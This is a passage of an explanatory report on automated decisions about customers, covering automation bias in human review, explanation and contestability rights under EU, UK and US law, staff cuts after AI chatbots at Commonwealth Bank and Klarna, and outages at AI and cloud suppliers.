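In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms after showing them suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers deliberately made some suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. Even the most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to about 46%.

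Training doesn't remove the problem either. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a course on using AI. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. Doctors who got correct suggestions scored about 85%, while those whose suggestions contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases scored about 73%.

A European Commission experiment came closer to the decisions companies make about customers. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose between two applicants for a loan or a job 12 times, and earned money according to how well a chosen applicant had actually performed. One group had no AI, another got advice from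 a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and the third used a "generic" model that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers warned the third group that relying on the model could lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory model as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. The fair model reduced gender bias in their choices but not nationality bias, because they overrode it to suit their own preferences. In interviews afterwards, participants said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness and asked for better guidance on when to override the AI.

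In a conference abstract about the experiment, Gaudeul and colleagues reported that participants followed the AI's advice in 55% of cases. Choosing between the two applicants at random would have matched the advice about half the time. So the participants often disagreed with the AI, but no more often when its advice was biased. The stakes were only a few euros, and a loan officer whose bank might face a discrimination lawsuit could be more careful.

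*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 policy documents that call for people to oversee public-sector algorithms. Some restrict decisions made without any human involvement, some require that staff have discretion, and some demand "meaningful" oversight. Green concludes that these policies depend on people reliably spotting an algorithm's mistakes, and that most research shows they can't. Automation bias persists after training and explicit instructions to check the system, and explanations of a model's output can make people trust wrong recommendations more.

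Reviewers who often override the software may also be reviewing badly. Green cites evidence that US judges frequently reject an algorithm's advice to release defendants before trial, and that they treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. He also warns that a reviewer in name only makes a faulty system seem safe and takes the blame when it fails, even though managers chose the system and set the conditions for the review.

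### When staff do catch the errors

The best-known evidence that reviewers sometimes reject a system's mistaken recommendations comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff there use a risk score to help decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. A technical fault made some of the scores wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score they saw was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

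This study followed real decisions with serious consequences, which most laboratory experiments don't. It covers only one agency and one kind of fault, and a badly wrong score may be easier to notice than a slightly biased one. Unlike Cigna's doctors, the hotline staff also knew what the caller had reported and could look up the family's records, so they could form a view that did not depend on the score.

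A little arithmetic shows how both sets of results can be right. Suppose the software gets a share p of cases wrong. The reviewer corrects a share d of those errors, but also spoils a share f of the decisions that were right. The error rate after review is:

p × (1 − d) + (1 − p) × f

If the software is wrong in 3% of cases, and a reviewer catches half of these errors but wrongly overrides 2% of the correct decisions, the error rate rises to 3.4%. If the same reviewer checks a group of customers for whom the software is wrong 12% of the time, the error rate falls to 7.8%. Review therefore helps most where the software is often wrong and the reviewer has information the software doesn't. A company can't tell whether its reviewers help if it hasn't measured the share of errors they catch or the share of correct decisions they wrongly override.

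### What an effective review requires

First, reviewers need enough time to read the evidence. A company can time experienced staff as they carefully review a sample of cases, then hire enough reviewers to handle every case at that pace. Its software can also flag any approval made in less time than it takes to open the file.

Reviewers should form their own opinion before they see the recommendation. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested several ways to make people think before accepting an AI's advice, including having them answer first. Among 199 participants, these methods reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explaining the advice did, although people liked them less. If answering first takes too long for every case, a company can require it for a random one in 20. Comparing those answers with the reviewer's usual decisions will show how much the recommendation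 sways them.

The company can measure d by attaching wrong recommendations to cases with known answers and mixing them into the normal workload, while the software blocks the results from reaching customers. A reviewer who handles 40 cases a day, one in 50 of them planted, will see about 200 planted errors in a working year, enough to estimate the share they catch to within about seven percentage points. The company can measure f in the same way, using correct recommendations on other cases with known answers.

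Planting errors among the system's recommendations may also keep reviewers alert. In a study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005), people searching images for a target object missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. As software improves, its mistakes become rarer, so a reviewer is more likely to miss each one.

Companies should track how often reviewers override the software, but that number alone can mislead. If the software is wrong in 3% of cases, a perfect reviewer agrees with it 97% of the time, and so does a reviewer who overrides 3% of cases at random. A reviewer who approves everything agrees with it 100% of the time. To tell these reviewers apart, a second person needs to decide a sample of both the approved and the overridden cases without seeing the recommendation or the first reviewer's answer.

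Finally, the reviewer needs the authority to reverse the decision without losing pay or risking dismissal. NaviHealth's coordinators could extend a patient's stay, but each extra day counted against their target. A better target would be the share of a coordinator's decisions that an independent reviewer confirms, whether or not they match the tool's estimate.

Reviewing cases by hand costs money. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created PxDx, told ProPublica that having doctors review each rejection this way would be an "administrative hassle" and would mean hiring many more of them. Green argues that a government agency should not use an algorithm for high-stakes decisions unless it has evidence that its reviewers are effective. For small claims, an insurer could instead let the software approve the ones that match and pay the rest unless a doctor has time to read the file.

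## Reasons for a decision and the means to contest it

Nick van Terheyden got Cigna to pay for his blood test only after an outside doctor had read his medical record. To get a decision reversed, a customer usually needs to know what the company relied on and show that it was wrong. Many customers get a reason too vague to check, or none at all.

### Why companies don't give a useful reason

A customer who gets no useful reason for a decision can't tell whether the model is too complex for anyone to summarise, the company knows the reason and is withholding it, or nobody at the company knows.

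Some models combine hundreds of variables, and the effect of each depends on the others, so their calculations are hard to follow. Cofone and Strandburg (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* that this difficulty is often exaggerated. The company chose the model, and a simpler one may perform nearly as well. Even if nobody can follow a model's calculation, the company can disclose what the model predicts, what data its developers used and how often it is wrong.

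The two law professors are more concerned about companies that know the reason and withhold it. They describe this as a principal-agent problem, in which one party (the agent) acts for another (the principal), who can't see how well the agent does the job. They treat the public as the principal and companies that decide on credit, housing or jobs as its agents, because the law requires these companies to serve some public aims, such as avoiding discrimination. Without outsiders knowing, a company may then spend too little on accuracy, or work only on the errors that people notice. A lender, for example, sees every loan that goes unpaid but rarely learns that a customer it refused would have repaid.

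The professors' main proposal is useful even if, as a lender's managers might argue, they work for its owners and not the public. The professors would first require companies to disclose how often they make each type of error for each group of customers, since these figures don't reveal the formula or help anyone cheat. If the errors were lopsided, the company would have to justify them or disclose more. However, a lender could only measure how many good customers it refuses by approving some of the people its model rejects and seeing who repays.

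There is less evidence about companies where nobody knows the reason for a decision. Cofone and Strandburg cite a 2021 article by Ryan Calo and Danielle Citron, who found that officials at US public agencies did not seem to understand automated systems they had commissioned. The October 2026 survey of British financial firms suggests many have a similar problem with the AI systems they buy. Forcing such a company to disclose its reasons achieves little. The court in the Lokken case could order UnitedHealth to disclose how nH Predict works, but no court can obtain a record of the data behind a refusal if the company never kept one.

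### One loan refusal explained in three ways

Suppose a lender scores applicants with a simple formula, in which income and debt are in thousands of dollars:

score = 600 + 2 × income − 10 × debt + 6 × years of credit history

The lender approves anyone who scores 590 or more. According to its records, one applicant earns $40,000, owes $15,000 and has a five-year credit history. Her score is 600 + 80 − 150 + 30 = 560, so the lender refuses her.

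In fact she owes only $9,000, but the lender's records still include a $6,000 car loan that she repaid last year. With the correct figure she would have scored 620 and got the loan.

The lender can explain its refusal with *reason codes*, standard phrases for the factors that counted most against her. It can choose them by comparing her with an average applicant, who in this example earns $45,000, owes $8,000, has a seven-year credit history and scores 652. She gets 70 fewer points than the average applicant for debt, 12 fewer for credit history and 10 fewer for income. The lender's letter lists the two largest differences, debt and credit history.

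A *feature attribution* gives her the numbers themselves, which add up to the 92-point gap between the two scores. The lender can calculate them exactly for a formula this simple, but has to estimate them for complex models. One estimation method, LIME, makes many small changes to the customer's details, records the model's output for each and fits a simple formula to the results.

A *counterfactual explanation* describes a change that would have led to a different decision. For example, a company might tell a rejected applicant that reducing her debt by $3,000 would have raised her score by the 30 points she needed.

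| Form | What the lender tells her |
|---|---|
| Reason codes | "Level of debt too high. Credit history too short." |
| Feature attribution | Debt −70 points, credit history −12, income −10, compared with the average applicant |
| Counterfactual explanation | "With $3,000 less debt you would have been approved." |

All three explanations correctly describe how the formula treated her record, but none shows that the record is wrong, because each treats the $15,000 as correct. She knows she has debts, so she may well believe they are too high, and she can't tell from "$3,000 less" what total the lender used.

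*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) discusses a similar case, in which a bank refuses a mortgage because the applicant's debt-to-income ratio was recorded wrongly. A counterfactual can expose such an error if it states a limit on the figure that was recorded wrongly. If the lender in the example had written "you would have been approved with debts of $12,000 or less", the applicant would have known something was wrong, because she owes $9,000. But the lender could just as truthfully have written that she needed $15,000 more income or five more years of credit history, which would have given her no reason to check her debts. Huang and Grote recommend a simpler approach: showing customers the record and asking them to confirm it. A line reading "Car loan: $6,000" would help this applicant more than any of the three explanations.

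### Recourse and contestability

The advice to reduce her debt by $3,000 offers the applicant recourse, meaning something she can change to get a better decision next time. Recourse can hide the need for contestability, which is a customer's practical ability to challenge a past decision and have it reversed. If she pays off $3,000, the lender's records will show debts of $12,000, her score will rise to 590 and she will get the loan. The advice will seem to have worked, although she qualified all along, and the car loan will still be on her record the next time she applies.

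Two papers from 2026 distinguish recourse from contestability in different ways. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, by Freiesleben, Meding and König, argues that recourse assumes the decision was right, while contestability starts from the possibility that it was wrong. For Huang and Grote, recourse concerns a future decision and contestability a past one. They define contestability as giving customers information they can use as grounds for demanding that the company revoke its decision.

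The papers also differ on how strong the customer's evidence must be. Huang and Grote require only enough to show a serious possibility of error, so that the company has to review the case. Freiesleben and colleagues look for evidence that should make the company reverse the decision by its own standards. They compare three things:

- whether the customer would in fact repay, written y;
- the decision her true details x justify, which is to approve if her real probability of repaying, p(x), is above the lender's threshold τ;
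- the decision the lender actually made, which was to approve only if its model's estimate from the recorded details, p̂(x̃), was above τ.

The car loan makes x̃ differ from x, so the lender's decision differs from the one it would want to make.

By this standard, the usual explanations prove little. Suppose LIME indicates that asking for a larger loan would have improved the applicant's chances, which sounds absurd. Freiesleben and colleagues show mathematically that such a conflict with common sense, even when common sense is right, doesn't establish that the model is wrong about her, though it may well be wrong about somebody with similar details.

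They identify three stronger kinds of evidence, including proof that a record is wrong and relevant facts that the model never considered, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job. If a rejected applicant proves that she owes $9,000 rather than the recorded amount, and the model approves her with the corrected figure, the lender can defend its refusal only by doubting its own model.

The last ground for contesting a decision is that models that are equally accurate overall can disagree about a particular customer, because developers make many arbitrary choices when building them. If 70 of 100 such models would refuse her a loan and 30 would approve it, at least 30 must be wrong about her, whichever answer is right. Her refusal therefore depended partly on chance, but the lender can fairly reply that most of the models agree with it.

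Huang and Grote also cover discrimination, which Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately set aside. If a lender refuses a woman but would have approved an otherwise identical man, she has grounds to demand a review, even if her debts were the main reason for the refusal. That counterfactual doesn't show her what she could change to get the loan, so one explanation can rarely serve both purposes. A company can also choose whichever true counterfactual suits it best, a practice known as explanation hacking. Huang and Grote therefore suggest letting customers put a limited number of their own "what if" questions to the model, with help from a case worker who knows what to ask, though they admit this would be expensive.

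### Where a challenge breaks down

Customers need more than an explanation to contest a decision. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) divides a challenge into five stages, each depending on the one before. The table applies them to the loan applicant.

| What is missing | What happens to the applicant |
|---|---|
| A reason | The lender tells her only that it has declined her application. |
| Evidence | She learns that her debts are too high but can't see the $15,000 figure. |
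| Somewhere to appeal | She can prove she repaid the car loan, but the lender accepts no appeals. |
| Standards for the appeal | An employee hears her appeal but has no rules for when to reverse a decision. |
| A remedy | The lender admits the mistake but doesn't correct the record. |

Stewart collected 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025, in areas such as credit, housing, employment and health care, and recorded the main barrier claimants faced in each. The main barrier was access to evidence in 126 cases, or 75% (the paper prints 74%), and the lack of a reason in 7%. Claimants still won 102 of the 120 cases that had ended. They won 101 of the 109 in which they had at least partial access to evidence, but only one of the 11 in which they had none. All four claimants who got a detailed explanation but no evidence lost.

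The cases are a poor sample of customers' disputes. Among regulatory actions, Stewart included formal findings, consent decrees and settlements above $50,000, most of which also met the paper's definition of success, so some cases are in the sample because they succeeded. Hertz's decision to waive Adam Foley's $350 bill would not have qualified. Government agencies and well-funded public-interest groups brought 85 of the 120 completed cases and obtained evidence in all 85, which an ordinary renter or patient could not expect to do.

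Some of the coding is also doubtful. Stewart, who coded the cases alone, lists six lawsuits against online platforms as having full access to evidence, but courts dismissed these suits before the claimants could demand internal documents. Stewart also attributes all six losses to Section 230, the US law that shields platforms from liability for what users post, yet the Supreme Court decided one of them, *Twitter v. Taamneh*, under anti-terrorism law.

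The low figure for missing reasons is the least reliable guide to what happens outside court, because someone who never learns why a company refused her, or that software was involved, is unlikely to sue. In Stewart's sample, lack of evidence was the main barrier about ten times as often as lack of a reason. If customers without a reason are one-tenth as likely to go to court as those with a reason but no evidence, the two barriers would be about equally common among customers generally. Stewart acknowledges that the sample can't show which barrier is most common overall, or that giving people evidence would make them win.

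### The right to an explanation in the European Union

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Article 22 allows them only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. For decisions based on a contract or consent, the company must at least let the customer give her point of view, contest the decision and have a person intervene. Article 15 entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and to a copy of her data.

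These rights would mean little if each company involved could say that another had made the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued that it only calculated scores and that lenders decided what to do with them. The Court of Justice of the European Union disagreed in *OQ v Land Hessen* (December 2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling. The court held that the score itself counts as an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it, as National Law Review explains. According to the law firm Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* (2024), the court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the customer never invokes it.

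The second major ruling arose after an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman known in the case as CK. It did so because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her insufficiently creditworthy, yet the score the agency disclosed to her suggested that her credit was very good. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting".

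In October 2019 an Austrian court found that the agency had not given CK a proper explanation. The agency still gave her nothing more, and the authority responsible for enforcing the judgment refused to do so. More than five years later, the CJEU confirmed in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that she had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, because she had to be able to understand the explanation and use it to contest the decision.

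The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says that it could be appropriate to tell a customer how far the result would have changed with different data. This counterfactual explanation would not, on its own, have revealed the loan applicant's car loan. Her right to a copy of her data would be more useful if she knew to ask for it, since the CJEU held that access must let people check that their data are correct.

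It is less clear whether customers may test the model. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR can be read to include a limited right to try other inputs, while Stewart points out that the SCHUFA ruling did not address the question. A company can also argue that Article 22 doesn't apply because an employee approved the decision, so the quality of human review matters legally as well as practically.

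### The United Kingdom and the United States

Britain has loosened its version of these rules. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with new articles that apply only to decisions made from 5 February 2026 onwards, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. Companies may now let software alone make significant decisions in many more circumstances, though limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. They must tell customers about any such decision and let them comment on it, contest it and ask for a person to intervene.

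The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describes the result as "a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*. This puts more of the burden on customers, who have to notice a bad decision and object to it. A change in the act could help them by treating a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, so a company can't avoid the safeguards by having a reviewer approve everything. How much this helps depends on what counts as meaningful. The ICO published draft guidance on the new rules in March 2026.

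US federal law has no general equivalent of Article 22, but it has required lenders to explain refusals for decades. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must send an adverse-action notice that gives the specific main reasons or tells the applicant that she can request them. It can't just say that she failed to reach the required score or meet its internal standards. The notice can still be brief. The regulation's official commentary says that more than four reasons are unlikely to help, and that a lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

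A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, applies if the lender used a report from a credit bureau. The lender must then name the bureau and tell the applicant that she can get a free copy of her report and dispute errors in it. Stewart correctly objects that the applicant still can't check the lender's calculation or test whether a correction would change the outcome. The free report may still reveal the car loan if the mistake is in the bureau's file, but not if it is only in the lender's own database.

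Regulation B covers credit, not automated decisions in general. It normally doesn't require a notice when a card company declines a payment in a shop, so the woman at the garage could still see only the word "declined". A car rental company that bills for a dent doesn't have to send a notice either.

### Trade secrets and gaming

One of the two main reasons companies give for disclosing less is that competitors could copy a model that was expensive to build. Cofone and Strandburg accept that secrecy can encourage innovation, but they think the argument is weaker for decision systems than for ordinary products. A competitor can buy a rival's machine and take it apart, which limits how long its design stays secret, but can't do the same with a lender's model because each customer sees only one decision. Outsiders also can't judge the model's quality, so secrecy may protect a bad model as well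 as a good one.

Under the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, a company that claims a trade secret must give the information to the regulator or court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's. National law may not set a general rule that denies customers access. This process protects the formula better than publishing it would, but it is slow for someone who wants a phone contract.

The other argument is that customers will game the system if they know how it works. According to Cofone and Strandburg, disclosure creates a serious risk only if four conditions hold:

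- the model relies on an imperfect stand-in for what the company wants to know;
- customers can change the characteristic that the company discloses;
- changing it is cheap enough to be worthwhile;
- the change improves the customer's result without making her any more deserving of it.

A borrower who pays off $3,000 of debt has become a safer customer, so she is not gaming the lender, but one who hides the debt by borrowing from a relative may be. The argument is much stronger for fraud checks. If a bank reveals that it never examines payments below $200, thieves can split a large payment into small ones with almost no effort or expense, and all four conditions hold.

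Letting customers test a model carries a similar risk. Stewart proposes allowing each person who receives an adverse decision up to 50 queries, and limiting access to licensed representatives where fraud is a concern. A limit on each person may not be enough, because a criminal group with 1,000 refused accounts could pool 50,000 queries. If the tool returns exact scores, even three queries can be too many, because the loan applicant could change her income, debt and credit history one at a time and work out the lender's whole formula.

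But she doesn't need the formula to correct the mistake. The lender could show her the details on file, let her submit proof that one is wrong, and rerun the decision with the corrected figure. It would only have to tell her that its records now show debts of $9,000 and that it has approved the loan. A bank could handle many blocked payments the same way. For example, it could verify the customer's identity and then correct an old address, without revealing which combination of signs triggered the block.

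## Reduced staff, supplier outages and the capacity to carry on

An employee can correct an old address on a blocked customer's file in minutes, provided the bank still has enough staff who know how. Many companies automate so they can employ fewer of these people. This saves money while the software works, but it leaves fewer people to take over if the software fails.

### How job cuts remove the fallback

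Suppose a company gets 10,000 customer contacts a day. Three-quarters are simple and take an employee 5 minutes each. The rest take 9 minutes, so the average is 6 minutes and the work takes 1,000 staff hours a day. The company buys a chatbot and forecasts a containment rate of 80%, meaning 80% of contacts will end without reaching a person. It expects staff to spend 6 minutes on each of the remaining 2,000 contacts, or 200 hours a day, and cuts jobs to match.

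The chatbot then contains only 75% of contacts, and they are the simple ones. Staff get the other 2,500 at 9 minutes each, which takes 375 hours, 175 more than forecast. The lower containment rate alone would have added 50 hours, and the longer cases alone would have added 100.

The chatbot still saves 625 staff hours a day. But the company has kept only 200 staff hours a day, enough for 1,333 of the 2,500 cases, so the backlog grows by nearly 1,170 customers a day. The planners mistakenly used the old average of 6 minutes per case. They could have avoided this by running the chatbot for a few months and timing the cases it passed on before cutting jobs.

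Hiring people again doesn't fix the problem quickly. Experienced staff know about exceptions that nobody wrote down, such as a hotel chain whose deposits the fraud model tends to wrongly flag as theft. New employees used to learn the job on simple cases, but the chatbot now handles those, so they have to start with the hard ones.

### Commonwealth Bank's voice bot

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest bank, announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot to answer calls. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, according to ITPro's *Australia's biggest bank cut staff for AI, then it backtracked*.

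Even if that figure was right, it seems too small to justify the cuts. At ten minutes each, 2,000 calls take about 333 hours, the work of nine people on a 38-hour week. Allowing for breaks, training and gaps between calls might raise this to 15. The bank may have had other reasons for cutting the remaining 30 jobs.

Staff told their union that calls were increasing. The Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* says the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones. When the bank would not be open about its call volumes, the union took it to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

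In August the bank withdrew the cuts and apologised to the 45 employees. It told Information Age, an Australian technology publication, that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the jobs were not redundant. The union says that the bank let the employees keep their jobs, move to another job at the bank or leave with a payment, and that managers admitted they had not properly considered that an increase in calls would last for months.

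None of this proves that the bot failed, because it could have taken 2,000 calls a week while other calls grew by more than that. But if the union's account is right, the bank was cutting staff when it already had too few.

Commonwealth Bank could easily reverse its decision to cut 45 jobs because it did so within weeks and the jobs were less than 2% of its roughly 2,400 contact-centre positions. A company that had dismissed half of its staff a year earlier would have had to recruit and train replacements. The bank still lost some experience, because Kathryn Sullivan, who had worked there for 25 years and helped test the chatbot's responses, decided not to return.

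### Klarna's cuts and its hiring pilot

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, describes a much smaller retreat from AI in customer support than news reports often do. Those reports say it replaced its support staff with AI and had to hire them back.

Klarna first stopped hiring for about a year, and its workforce shrank by around 22% to 3,500, according to heise online's *Payment service provider Klarna has not been hiring for a year*. On 27 February 2024 Klarna (2024) announced that an AI assistant built with OpenAI had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of Klarna's customer service chats. It said the assistant did the work of 700 full-time agents, matched human agents on customer satisfaction and reduced repeat enquiries by 25%.

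The figure of 700 suggests that most of these conversations were simple. If each agent works 160 hours a month, 700 agents have about three minutes for each of the 2.3 million conversations, although agents can handle several chats at once. Fortune (2024) pointed out that the 700 were not Klarna employees who had lost their jobs, since Klarna outsourced its customer service.

In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that too much emphasis on cost had led to "lower quality" and that customers should always be able to reach a person. The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025), a reprint of the Bloomberg interview, reports that Klarna had begun a pilot with two new customer service agents and hoped eventually to replace its few thousand outsourced agents. Siemiatkowski later said that hiring for customer-facing jobs let Klarna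 depend less on outsourcing, according to PYMNTS's *Klarna Promises Customers ‘Human Connection’ Amid AI Adoption*. The new employees would therefore replace contractors more than they replaced the AI.

Meanwhile, the assistant's share of the work kept growing. Within two weeks of the Bloomberg interview, Siemiatkowski said it was doing the work of 800 agents, according to March's *Klarna Isn’t Backing Down from AI in Customer Service* (2025). He said AI often handled basic tasks better than people, while customers with complex problems were more satisfied with a skilled agent. By November 2025 he was claiming that the assistant did the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million, according to GPA's *[Sweden] Klarna claims AI agent can do the work of 853 employees* (2025).

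Klarna's *Form 6-K* (2026), a filing with the US financial regulator, supports the claim that the savings lasted. In the last quarter of 2025 the company spent $51 million on customer service and operations, 10% more than a year earlier, while the value of purchases made through Klarna rose by 32%. The cost per $1,000 of purchases therefore fell from about $1.57 to $1.32. The company had 49% fewer employees than at the end of 2022. These figures cover more than customer service, and they don't show how many customers got their problems solved.

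IBTimes UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire* (November 2026) still used Klarna as an example. The company did resume hiring for customer service, but its AI was doing more work than it had before its chief executive admitted the mistake.

### When AI assists staff instead of replacing them

The best evidence that AI improves customer service comes from a company that gave it to its human agents. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 support agents at a business software firm. The firm introduced a language model, trained partly on its best agents' conversations, that suggested replies for agents to use, edit or ignore. Because the firm introduced the tool gradually, the researchers could compare agents who had it with those still waiting.

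With the tool, agents solved 15% more problems per hour on average. Less skilled and less experienced agents gained the most. The best agents became only slightly faster, and the quality of their work fell a little.

The study also covered periods when the tool stopped working. Agents who had used it still solved problems faster than they had before they got it, which suggests they had learned from its advice. The AI had improved this company's ability to carry on during an outage. The data came from 2020 and 2021, and agents may learn less from a current model that writes the whole reply for them.

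If agents become 15% more productive, a company can handle the same number of contacts with 13% fewer agents. If it keeps them all, it has spare capacity when something breaks.

Some companies report that fully automated service has lasted too. Bank of America said in August 2025 that Erica, an assistant it launched in 2018, was handling about 58 million interactions a month. The bank has kept its branches and phone lines. The 58 million figure includes alerts that customers may not have asked for, so it is a better measure of how much customers use Erica than of how many calls it prevents.

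### Outages at AI and cloud suppliers

On 3 September 2026, three large AI services had outages at the same time. Outages are common, but it is unusual for all three to fail together, according to *Widespread AI outage underway* (Walker, 2026).

Anthropic's incident lasted 2 hours and 57 minutes and affected three Claude models, according to a copy of its status record in Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026). Anthropic blamed an infrastructure problem. The incident affected Claude's API, through which other companies' software uses the model, so their chatbots could fail too. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that SpaceXAI, which develops Grok, traced an outage to its computing centre in Memphis, and that some of its services failed for about three and a half hours. OpenAI had a routing error for 34 minutes and then a second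 period of errors. Its notices listed ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex but not its API, so a company whose chatbot used the API may not have noticed any problem.

The providers have identified no common cause for the outages. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* leaves open whether they overlapped by chance or because of an unseen shared dependency.

OpenAI's reports on other incidents describe ordinary mistakes in running a large service. On 4 March 2026, a scheduling system ran a large batch of queued jobs at once, which left too little capacity for about 30 minutes, according to OpenAI (2026). On 14 July, a configuration change sent ChatGPT's web traffic to a small part of the available capacity, and engineers took about 40 minutes to restore the service, OpenAI reported.

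During an outage on 2 June, OpenAI wrongly rejected Codex requests with an error code that normally means a customer has sent too many requests. If a support chatbot got this code, its software might slow down and try again when it should switch to a fallback.

The fault can also lie with a company the deployer has never heard of. In July 2026 OpenAI said it was working with a "downstream infrastructure provider" to fix an incident that affected 12 parts of its API. OpenAI had not named the provider when BTW Media reported on the incident, so a bank that used the API could not have checked whether its second supplier depended on the same provider.

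Three cloud failures in late 2025 show how one fault can disable both a service and its fallback. On 20 October, two automated processes at Amazon Web Services interfered with each other and deleted the internet address of a database service in Virginia. According to Amazon's account, engineers restored the database within three hours, but other services that relied on it had problems for most of the day. These included Amazon Connect, which many companies use to run their call centres, and some callers got busy tones or error messages. A company that ran its chatbot and phone line on Amazon's systems in Virginia could have lost both.

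Amazon's own support site also failed that day. Amazon had designed it to skip an account check if the check didn't respond. The check did respond, but with wrong answers, so the site locked out legitimate customers.

Nine days later, a faulty configuration change at Microsoft disrupted its Azure cloud for more than eight hours. On 18 November, Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, also had an outage. A database change had doubled the size of a file used by its bot-detection model. Newer versions of Cloudflare's software crashed, and visitors to many websites, including ChatGPT, saw error pages. Older versions kept running but gave every visitor a bot score of zero. Cloudflare reported that sites with rules to block bots would have turned away many genuine visitors. A shop whose site was still online could easily have missed that it was blocking them.

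In November 2026 a further series of outages affected Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and several US government agencies. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the government and the companies found no evidence that the outages were linked. Microsoft said AI did not cause its outage, and there is no evidence that AI systems caused the others. The closest connection to AI was at the National Security Agency, where an official blamed the outage on repairs to security flaws that AI had helped to find.

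### Models that change or disappear

A supplier can also disrupt a company's service by replacing a model that works. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou asked two versions of GPT-4 whether numbers were prime. The March 2023 version got 84% right and the June version 51%, partly because the newer one responded less well to an instruction to reason step by step. A company's instructions to its chatbot can stop working in the same way, even if the new model is better overall.

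Suppliers usually let companies choose a fixed, dated version of a model, but they eventually retire it. Anthropic, for example, has promised at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. A company with hundreds of policy documents may need most of that time to retest its chatbot with a new model.

An AI supplier can withdraw access within days. In June 2025 Varun Mohan, the chief executive of the coding start-up Windsurf, said Anthropic had cut off most of the company's direct access to Claude with less than five days' notice. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf, and Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. Few banks or insurers will be bought by an AI company's rival, but any of them could lose a supplier through a contract dispute, a bankruptcy or a government order.

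### The backlog after a three-hour outage

Suppose a company gets 1,000 contacts an hour, of which software handles 800 and staff handle 200, though staff could handle 235 an hour if they had to. If the software fails for three hours, about the length of Claude's outage on 3 September, 3,000 customers make contact and staff deal with 705, leaving 2,295 unserved.

When the software returns, staff again get 200 new contacts an hour and have time for only 35 an hour from the backlog. They need about 66 hours to clear it, 22 times as long as the outage.

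This calculation assumes that contacts arrive at the same rate day and night, that staff work around the clock and that every case takes equally long. It also assumes that all the unserved customers wait for a person. If the software could handle its usual 80% of the backlog, staff would need only about 13 hours to clear the remaining 459 cases. Some customers would give up, which would shorten the queue without solving their problems, and others would lengthen it by calling two or three times. California's 15-minute limit on waiting for a person may not help customers there, because the law makes an exception for outages.

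The company's spare capacity matters more than the number of customers it fails to serve during the outage.

| Contacts staff can take per hour | Unserved after three hours | Hours to clear the backlog |
|---|---|---|
| 210 | 2,370 | 237 |
| 235 | 2,295 | 66 |
| 300 | 2,100 | 21 |

Raising capacity from 235 to 300 cuts the number of unserved customers by less than a tenth but the recovery time by two-thirds. At 9 minutes per contact, the increase requires about ten more people on each shift. They look unnecessary on an ordinary day, so a manager who wants to save money will probably cut them first.

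### Comparing the fallbacks

A *second supplier* is the only fallback that can replace the whole automated service at once. Suppose each of two suppliers is down 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year. If their outages are unrelated, both are down together for about 13 minutes a year. But if one in ten of the first supplier's outages also affects the second, both are down together for more than four hours a year. The second supplier may also be overloaded if thousands of other companies switch to it at the same moment.

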